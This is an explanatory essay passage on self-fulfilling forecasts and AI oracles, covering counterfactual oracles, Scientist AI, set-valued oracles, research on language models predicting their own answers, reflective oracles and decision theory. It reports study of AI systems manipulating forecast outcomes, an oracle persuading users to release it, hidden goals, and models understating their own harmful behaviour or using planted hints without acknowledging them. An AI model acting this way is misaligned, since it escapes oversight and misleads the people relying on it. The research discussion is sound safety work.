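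The protection is also easy to lose by accident. Suppose engineers train twenty versions of the system, release them all for a month and keep the one with the smallest error. In the example, a version that always announces 1 has an error of 0.20 and beats the honest version's 0.24, although no version was trained to influence the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a search over training methods can favour influence in this way. Reinforcement learning that tries various announcements and strengthens whichever score best would also favour it.

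They also consider a prediction market that publishes a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. If each trader has only a small weight, no trader can move the published figure much, so each does best by being nearly accurate, and the market's forecast ends up close to self-consistent. This safeguard is missing when millions of people consult a single system, because that system sets the published forecast alone.

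### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

Another approach is to ask the AI what would happen if its prediction had no influence. An *oracle*, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a device that occasionally erases an oracle's answer before anyone sees it. The designers score the oracle only on the erased answers, which cannot have influenced anything. Because the oracle cannot predict which answers the device will erase, it scores best by always predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

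In Grunberg and Modigliani's terms, the counterfactual oracle's answer is a private prediction that the oracle's users then publish. Publishing it can make it wrong, as with the pollster's 48. Suppose the event in the example has a probability of 45% if the system announces nothing. The oracle answers 45%, people read this, and the probability rises to 52.5%.

A warning can be useful because it leads people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose a dam has a 90% chance of failing this winter, and engineers will repair it if they read a forecast above 10%, which cuts the chance to 1%. No forecast is self-consistent, since any figure up to 10% leads to a 90% chance of failure and any higher figure leads to 1%. The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, so it gives 90%, and the engineers repair the dam. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same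 point about predictions of future risks, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, makes it about predictions of disease.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world because it assumes nobody will read it, while anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer. His example is a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, and it will affect how much money they provide. The objection is right about the founder but applies much less to the dam engineers, who want to know what will happen if they do nothing. Which kind of answer is better depends on whether the reader is deciding whether to act or planning around what everyone else will do.

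Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits how much information an answer can carry. Their main worry was that an oracle would persuade its users to release it, and the limit makes this harder. It is less useful against self-fulfilling forecasts, because even a one-digit answer can start a bank run.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have built these ideas into a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. The first version, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), relied on counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event would be if somebody immediately deleted the system's answer. The paper acknowledges that if the imagined situation contradicts what the system has learned, the probability is undefined and any answer could seem valid.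 As a precaution, it suggests asking a second copy of the system whether showing the answer to people might cause harm.

The later version faces the influence directly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, separate a *Predictor*, which estimates probabilities, from a *Scaffold*, which is ordinary code that decides what to publish. The Scaffold can ask the Predictor what would happen if it published a given figure q. The figure it publishes should satisfy

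q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate of the probability of y given x, and "do" means that somebody sets the published figure from outside. This is Simon's f(P) = P, with the Predictor's estimate of the response function in place of the real one.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the equation may have several solutions or none. If there are several, the Scaffold chooses one by written rules that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted harm. Under that rule, it would publish 0 in the first bank example. If there are none, it can publish a figure that comes as close as possible to satisfying the equation. For the dam, that would be a figure just above 10%. The repairs would get done, but the engineers would learn little from the figure about the danger they were in.

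The Predictor's training has to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that nothing in it rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of publishing its answers. Engineers therefore can't choose between saved versions by their accuracy after release, which also rules out the contest between twenty versions. They may add records of what happened after release to the data for a later training run. The later Predictor then learns from events that the earlier one influenced, as the bank's model does, but its training treats those records as fixed.

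*AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the design removes the Predictor's incentive to manipulate people or acquire influence. Bengio and colleagues make a more qualified claim, which takes the form of a bound:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. They argue that R is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harm. The inequality follows from their assumptions, but their arguments that R and C are small are informal, and they have specified only the requirements for the step that turns raw text into suitable training data. They also exclude misuse and harm from honest mistakes. An honest forecast can still cause harm,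 so protection against a self-fulfilling bank run depends on the Scaffold's rules and the Predictor's ability to foresee the run.

### Publishing a range

Heitzig would prefer to leave the system no choice among self-consistent forecasts, because he worries that any such freedom could let a capable system develop hidden goals, such as a preference for worlds that are easier to predict. His oracle therefore publishes a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule.

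Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle publishes the set C. A reader who sees a set may narrow it down and act on part of it, so Heitzig requires the set to contain the result of every such narrowing, and nothing else:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

He proves that such sets always exist and that one of them is contained in all the others. The oracle publishes this smallest set or, in a simpler version, the smallest such interval. Unlike Simon's theorem, the proof still holds if the response has jumps.

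The interval is easy to find if a higher forecast never lowers the probability, the probability doesn't jump as the forecast changes, and publishing a range never leads to a probability outside those that the individual forecasts in it would produce. One end of the interval is then the probability if the oracle publishes nothing. The other is the self-consistent forecast reached by starting from that probability and repeatedly correcting for the forecast's own effect. If the bank in the first example has a 40% chance of failing when the oracle publishes nothing, the corrections go from 40% to 35%, 28% and 20%, and eventually approach 0. The oracle therefore publishes "between 0% and 40%".

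For a bank with a 60% chance of failing, the same rule gives "between 60% and 100%", although publishing a forecast of 0 would have saved the bank and proved correct. Here Heitzig disagrees with Bengio and colleagues, whose Scaffold may choose the less harmful forecast. His rule keeps hidden preferences out of the forecast, but it also excludes good ones. For the bank, an open rule for avoiding harm seems better to me, provided that people, not the Predictor, write it. Heitzig offers his rule as one the Scaffold could use, and notes that the Scaffold publishes one figure whereas his oracle publishes a set.

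Both proposals depend on a good estimate of the response function. Heitzig lists estimating it for reports that the oracle never makes as an open question, since we can observe outcomes only for the published report. The pollster had the same difficulty because each election gave her one point on the curve. An AI system that makes thousands of similar forecasts can collect many more points, but it will have few for rare forecasts, such as a warning that a large bank is about to fail, where misjudging people's reactions would do the most damage.

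## AI systems that predict their own answers

The AI forecasters discussed so far make predictions about banks, dams and voters. A language model can also be asked about itself, for example how it would answer a given prompt, which puts it in the position of Popper's machine or MacKay's Anna.

A language model takes a text, the *prompt*, and computes a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the software always picks the most probable one, which engineers call running at *temperature 0*, the same prompt gives the same answer every time, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding in the hardware. The model then works like a mathematical function f, where f(x) is its answer to prompt x.

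### Running a copy first

A copy of Popper's machine, started a day earlier, can predict what the machine will print. A language model is easy to copy because it is a file. An engineer can run a prompt on a copy on Monday and know how the original will answer it on Tuesday, without any theory of how the model works. If she tells nobody, she will be right, as MacKay's scientist is when he keeps his prediction to himself.

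Suppose x is "Is a hot dog a sandwich? Answer yes or no", and f(x) is "no". The engineer now adds a sentence to the prompt: "You will answer no." The model no longer receives x. It receives x together with a forecast y, and its answer is f(x, y). The added sentence is true only if

f(x, y) = y.

When a forecast of a model's answer is added to its prompt, the forecast is correct only if the model gives that answer to the new prompt. A published election forecast must likewise be correct after voters have read it. The model's answer to the original prompt no longer matters. The model may ignore the forecast, repeat it or contradict it. Suppose an engineer privately and correctly predicts that a model will answer "no" to a question. If the model repeats any forecast it is shown, adding "You will answer yes" to the prompt makes it answer "yes", so that forecast is also correct. If the model follows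 instructions, adding "Whatever this prompt says you will answer, answer the opposite" makes any forecast in the prompt wrong.

So MacKay's basic point carries over, since a forecast that was correct in the engineer's notebook may be false once the model reads it. But his scientist had to calculate how Anna would react to each note, because he could not take her back to one minute to four and hand her a different one. The engineer can run the model with each forecast, f(x, yes) and f(x, no), from the same starting point before the original has answered either. These two runs give her the whole response function, while the pollster could observe only one point on it per election.

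When answers are long, there are too many possible forecasts to try them all. She could instead put the model's answer into the prompt as the forecast, run the model again, and repeat with each new answer. There are only finitely many answers up to a given length, so the sequence must eventually return to an earlier one. It may settle on a self-consistent forecast or loop forever, as the contradicting model does with "no", "yes", "no".

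MacKay also asked whether Anna would be right to believe a forecast and mistaken to disbelieve it. A model at temperature 0 gives one answer to each prompt, so the prompt already settles whatever corresponds to believing the forecast. The engineer could imitate MacKay's two cases by adding to the prompt either that the forecast came from an exact copy of the model or that it came from a coin toss. MacKay would probably not have accepted the imitation, since he thought a computer handled only symbols for beliefs. But the model's single answer illustrates Hasker's objection that in a deterministic world Anna's opinion of the note is settled too. The only difference is that nobody can rerun her to find out what it is.

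A program can also consult a copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that send prompts to themselves through an API. A model that has seen something likely to bias it can leave that information out of the prompt, and the reply is the answer the model would have given without seeing it. Anna cannot do this, because there is no copy of her who never received the note. The model gets a conditional forecast of the kind Watkins proposed, namely its answer to x provided that the prompt contains nothing else.

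This method fails if the model sends the copy its entire prompt, including the instruction to consult a copy, because each copy will then consult another and none will answer.

### Predicting an answer without producing it

A model without access to a copy of itself has to estimate its own answer. In an example from *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), a model asked how it would reply to "Hi, my name is Eliza" may predict "Hello Eliza, I am Bob", when its real reply would be closer to "Hello Eliza, how can I assist you today?"

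Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested this kind of self-prediction on several models. They asked a model for some property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as the second character, without letting it write anything first. They then ran the prompt separately at temperature 0 and compared the prediction with the actual answer. They did not ask for the whole answer, because a model could ignore the question wrapped around the prompt and simply respond to the prompt, which would produce the answer without predicting it.

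Before being trained to predict their own answers, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. After training on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, it was right 49.4% of the time on kinds of prompt not included in the training.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model computes each word by passing the prompt through many layers. For a prompt that ends "Near the summits of Mount", the earlier layers might arrive at "Fuji", and the later ones might then extract its second letter, "u". This would explain why the trained models did no better than the guesser at predicting properties of longer answers, such as the main character of a story they would write or the length of a response. One pass through the layers may be enough to find the next word and perform a small operation on it,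 but writing a story takes hundreds of passes.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, without special training, could name a particular word of their own answer, from the first to the tenth, without writing out the words before it. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, was right 60% of the time and the worst 38%. Naming the first word needs no foresight because the model normally computes it in one pass, but it normally reaches the tenth only after at least nine more. Because the scores pool all ten positions, we can learn little from them about how far ahead a model can predict.

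Their other experiment comes closer to a real shortcut. They gave GPT-5.2 moral dilemmas with two options and recorded how often it chose each one over ten runs in which it reasoned at length. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning. These predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its own immediate choices were. Perhaps asking for a prediction just makes the model's quick answer more careful. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, it spread attention more widely over the text of the dilemma, which fits that explanation. Either way, a short calculation approximated the result of a much longer one. The theorem about shortcuts allows this, since it rules out only a fast method that is right for every input.

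### Do models know themselves better than others know them?

Binder and colleagues were mainly interested in *introspection*, which they define as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from one's training data. They trained GPT-4o on the answers of Meta's Llama 70B. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted its own correctly 48.5% of the time, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, at 49.4% against 36.6%. More training examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35%.

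They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a third model. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. The model's self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what the earlier training had taught it about itself.

Later results conflict. Naphade and colleagues also found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, averaged over four tasks (p = 0.021). But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a critique of such findings, which is that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. The critics found no further advantage after accounting for this. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a similar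 concern about differences in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that calls the evidence mixed, reports that in that study models' stated opinions on whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself, although one pair of models showed it on one task. Their benchmark also includes a question close to the engineer's, namely whether adding something to a prompt would change the model's answer. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered one arithmetic problem correctly with 623. After Zeng and colleagues inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine runs out of ten and Gemini in all ten. When asked, both models said the insertion would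 not change their answer, though running a copy of each with and without it would very likely have shown that it did.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied habits rather than single answers, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They compared models' predictions with their behaviour on nine sets of tests, using a correlation that would be 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for useless ones. Models' predictions about themselves scored 0.04 when they saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" scored 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about *themselves* scored 0.35. Models also understated their own harmful behaviour compared with what they said about AI agents in general.

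Blandfort and Pawar reproduced the gains from Binder's kind of training. One Llama model's score rose from 45.8% to 73.6% on questions about its answers to particular prompts. But its score for describing how it usually behaves rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a stricter standard in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They accept that Binder's trained models may have had access that outsiders lacked, but note that a model simulating its own answer need not represent anything *about* its own states. They also re-examined experiments that resemble MacKay's cerebroscope, in which a model predicts labels that researchers computed from its internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the researchers broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models did little better than guessing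 the most common label.

Popper allowed that another machine might predict what a given machine cannot predict about itself, so his argument does not depend on whether GPT-4o or Llama itself is better at predicting Llama's answers.

### When training changes the answer

Training a model to describe its own behaviour can change that behaviour, much as publishing an election forecast can change the vote. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own tendency to agree, and the training changed the tendency. They call this "a fixed-point problem". An accurate record of the old model may be inaccurate for the new one, and a second round of training on a fresh record may change the behaviour again. Google's Gemma barely changed, so one round nearly reached a fixed point. Llama changed the most, and Blandfort and Pawar say that after training it partly described its old behaviour.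 But in their results, its predictions correlated more closely with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old (0.74).

Training can also remove a mismatch between a model's self-description and its behavior by changing the behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its account of itself agrees with what it does. If a model states a rule under which it should refuse a request and then complies, it can earn the reward by refusing next time or by relaxing the rule. Refusing makes the old self-description true through steering rather than learning. High accuracy after such training therefore doesn't show how much the model knew about itself beforehand.

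### Would any of this test Popper or MacKay?

None of these experiments tests Popper's claim that no general predictor can predict *all* its own future states in time. A score of 74% on properties of short answers is compatible with that claim, and a score of 100% would be too, since even the machine that only prints 0 predicts itself perfectly. A low score would not support the claim, because it may only mean that nobody has trained the model well enough. Zeng and colleagues ask models to predict their full output and score the prediction by its similarity to the real output. But a model could score well just by answering the prompt, which is why Binder and colleagues left such questions out.

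What the experiments can measure is how often shortcuts exist for the questions people actually ask, and Popper's proof says nothing about that.

MacKay's claim is easier to test on a machine. Researchers could run a copy of the model on x, put its answer into the prompt, run the model again, and repeat with the other possible answers. They could then count how many prompts have one forecast that the model still gives after reading it, several or none. None of the experiments above does this, though the arithmetic problem that became 622 comes close. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports that models use hints about the answer planted in their prompts, usually without acknowledging them. If models treat a forecast like a hint, many forecasts would come true because the model had read them.

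### An oracle that may toss a coin

The model that always contradicts its forecast has no self-consistent forecast if the forecast must be "yes" or "no". *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows that random answers can remove this difficulty for a large class of machines. It defines an oracle that answers questions about any program M, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability above a given number p. The oracle must say yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

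Suppose M queries the oracle about whether M itself outputs 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let q be the probability that the answer is yes, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is below ½, M outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always say yes, which makes q equal to 1, a contradiction.
- If q is above ½, M outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always say no, which makes q equal to 0, another contradiction.
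- If q is exactly ½, M outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer at random, as it does.

Turing's program Contrary defeats any oracle that must give definite answers. This oracle avoids this because it may toss a coin in the one case where a definite answer would be false. The lamp with a dial has the same solution at 50.

The general proof is similar to Simon's. In the pencil puzzle, the required answer jumps from "always yes" to "always no" as q passes ½. At ½ itself the rules allow every probability, so a vertical stroke joins the two parts of the graph, and the pencil must cross the diagonal on that stroke. Fallenstein and colleagues use a version of a fixed-point theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani, which covers rules that permit a range of values at a jump. They also prove that agents who use one such oracle to choose their actions play a Nash equilibrium,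 as von Neumann's Holmes and Moriarty do.

This does not give Popper's machine the foresight he said it could not have. The oracle gives M only the odds of its output, and M does not learn which output it will produce this time until the oracle answers. The oracle is also not an ordinary program. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can approach their answers through repeated revisions. The program may never be able to determine how close it has come, so it cannot guarantee an answer by a deadline. The paper also states that it is hard to justify assuming that all the players in a game consult the same oracle.

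### Beliefs about tomorrow's beliefs

A predictor that cannot yet know its output may still assign reasonable probabilities to it. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what other programs will output, and revises them every day as it proves more. For the machine that squares a number a million times, it could assign 50% for each digit until it had done the calculation. Its probabilities must be good enough that nobody with limited computing time can make unlimited profits by betting against them while risking only a limited amount.

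The program can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Consider the sentence "On day 100, this program will give this sentence a probability below 50%." If the program gives it 40% on day 100, the sentence is true, and if it gives it 60%, the sentence is false. This is like the opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%. *Logical Induction* proves two results about sentences like this one. Conditional on its later probability being exactly 50%, the program gives the sentence a very low probability, which is right because 50% is not below 50%. Conditional on its later probability being *extremely close* to 50%, the program gives the sentence about 50%. Replacing the exact condition with an approximate one solves the problem here, much as Kakade and Foster's gradual weights did.

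For ordinary statements, the program treats its own later probabilities as reliable. The probability it gives a statement, on the condition that it will later put that statement above 95%, is at least 95%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that such a program does not expect its future beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction.

Popper's scientist cannot know today what she will know tomorrow, but she can have precise expectations about it in the same way. If she now gives a conjecture a 70% chance, she might expect an even chance that tomorrow's work will prove it, raising her estimate to 100%, and an even chance that it will lower her estimate to 40%. The average of the two is her current 70%. But the theorems describe the program's behavior in the long run and do not guarantee that its probabilities will be good by a given date.

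### If the model had answered "yes"

Research on self-prediction and logical induction describes how a predictor can reason well while uncertain about its own output. A forecaster whose answers have effects also needs to know what would happen if it answered differently, and being uncertain about its answer is not enough to work that out.

Suppose a newspaper asks a model at temperature 0 whether a certain bank will fail this month, and the model answers "no". The bank's books are sound, nobody panics, and the bank survives. The banking regulator runs a copy of the model on the same prompt and prepares an emergency loan whenever the copy answers "yes". What would have happened if the model had answered "yes"?

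| What we imagine changing | The regulator's copy | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Only the word in the newspaper | Still answers "no", so there is no loan | Depositors panic and it fails |
| The model's answer wherever the model runs | Answers "yes", so the loan is ready | Depositors panic but it survives |

The forecast of "yes" would have been true in the first case and false in the second. A reader cannot tell from the bank, the prompt or the model which case the question refers to.

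Even when the model does not yet know its own answer, the probability that a bank fails given a "yes" may not show what a "yes" would do to that bank. Suppose that before the run the newspaper's editor gives "yes" a 10% chance and asks how likely the bank is to fail if the answer is "yes". The model usually says "yes" about banks with hidden losses, which no emergency loan would cure, so she should think failure very likely. But this bank has no hidden losses. Her estimate reflects the losses that a "yes" usually indicates, not the effect a "yes" would have on this bank. Once she knows that the answer is "no", even her original question has no ordinary answer, because it asks for a probability given something she knows did not happen.

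Rerunning the model does not show what would happen if it gave a different answer to the same prompt. An engineer can compute f(x, y) for any forecast y, but each result is the model's answer to a different prompt. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the difficulty as an agent asking "What would happen if f(x) = c?" when in fact f(x) = b. For a deterministic program, this is like asking what would follow if 7 × 8 were 54. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) asks which laws of logic would have to break for a program to output something else, and says that the question may be meaningless.

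Ordinary logic makes things worse, because it counts any "if" statement as true when its first half is false. Since the model answers "no", the statement "if the model answers 'yes', every bank in the world will fail" is true. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses a version of this called the *five-and-ten problem*, in which a program has to choose between $5 and $10. Suppose the program comes to believe that if it takes the $10 it will get nothing. It then takes the $5, and ordinary logic counts its belief as true because it never takes the $10. This loosely resembles Merton's bank, where a false belief brought about the evidence for itself.

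Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the problem by assumption. In their example, a world pays an agent $20 for one action and $15 for the other. To compare the two, the agent needs a second program that gives the outcome of each action. This program only has to be right about the action the agent actually takes. They take its answer for the other action as given and suggest, for a robot, imagining that someone replaces the output signal of its decision-making part. This is the first row of the table. Simon's response function uses the same approach, as does the Scaffold about what would happen if somebody set the published figure from outside. This is harmless for one pollster and one newspaper, because nobody else is running a copy of the pollster.

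*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, supports the second row. In their theory, an agent should imagine changes in everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure, and in nothing else. This gives a sensible answer about an exact copy. But suppose the regulator uses last year's version of the model, which agrees with this year's on 95% of questions about banks. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they need a method for working out how such a program would behave if this year's model answered differently. They expect a decision-maker to need only a narrow part of that method, which may be easier to develop.

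An engineer could try to test this by making the newspaper's model give a random answer one time in a hundred and recording what happens to the banks, but the result would depend on how the two programs are connected. If the regulator's copy makes its own random draws, it will usually say "no" when the newspaper's model says "yes" by chance, and the records will support the first row. If both use the same random numbers, the records will support the second. Neither result would show what the regulator's copy would have answered if the newspaper's model, with no random numbers, had said "yes" to the same prompt.
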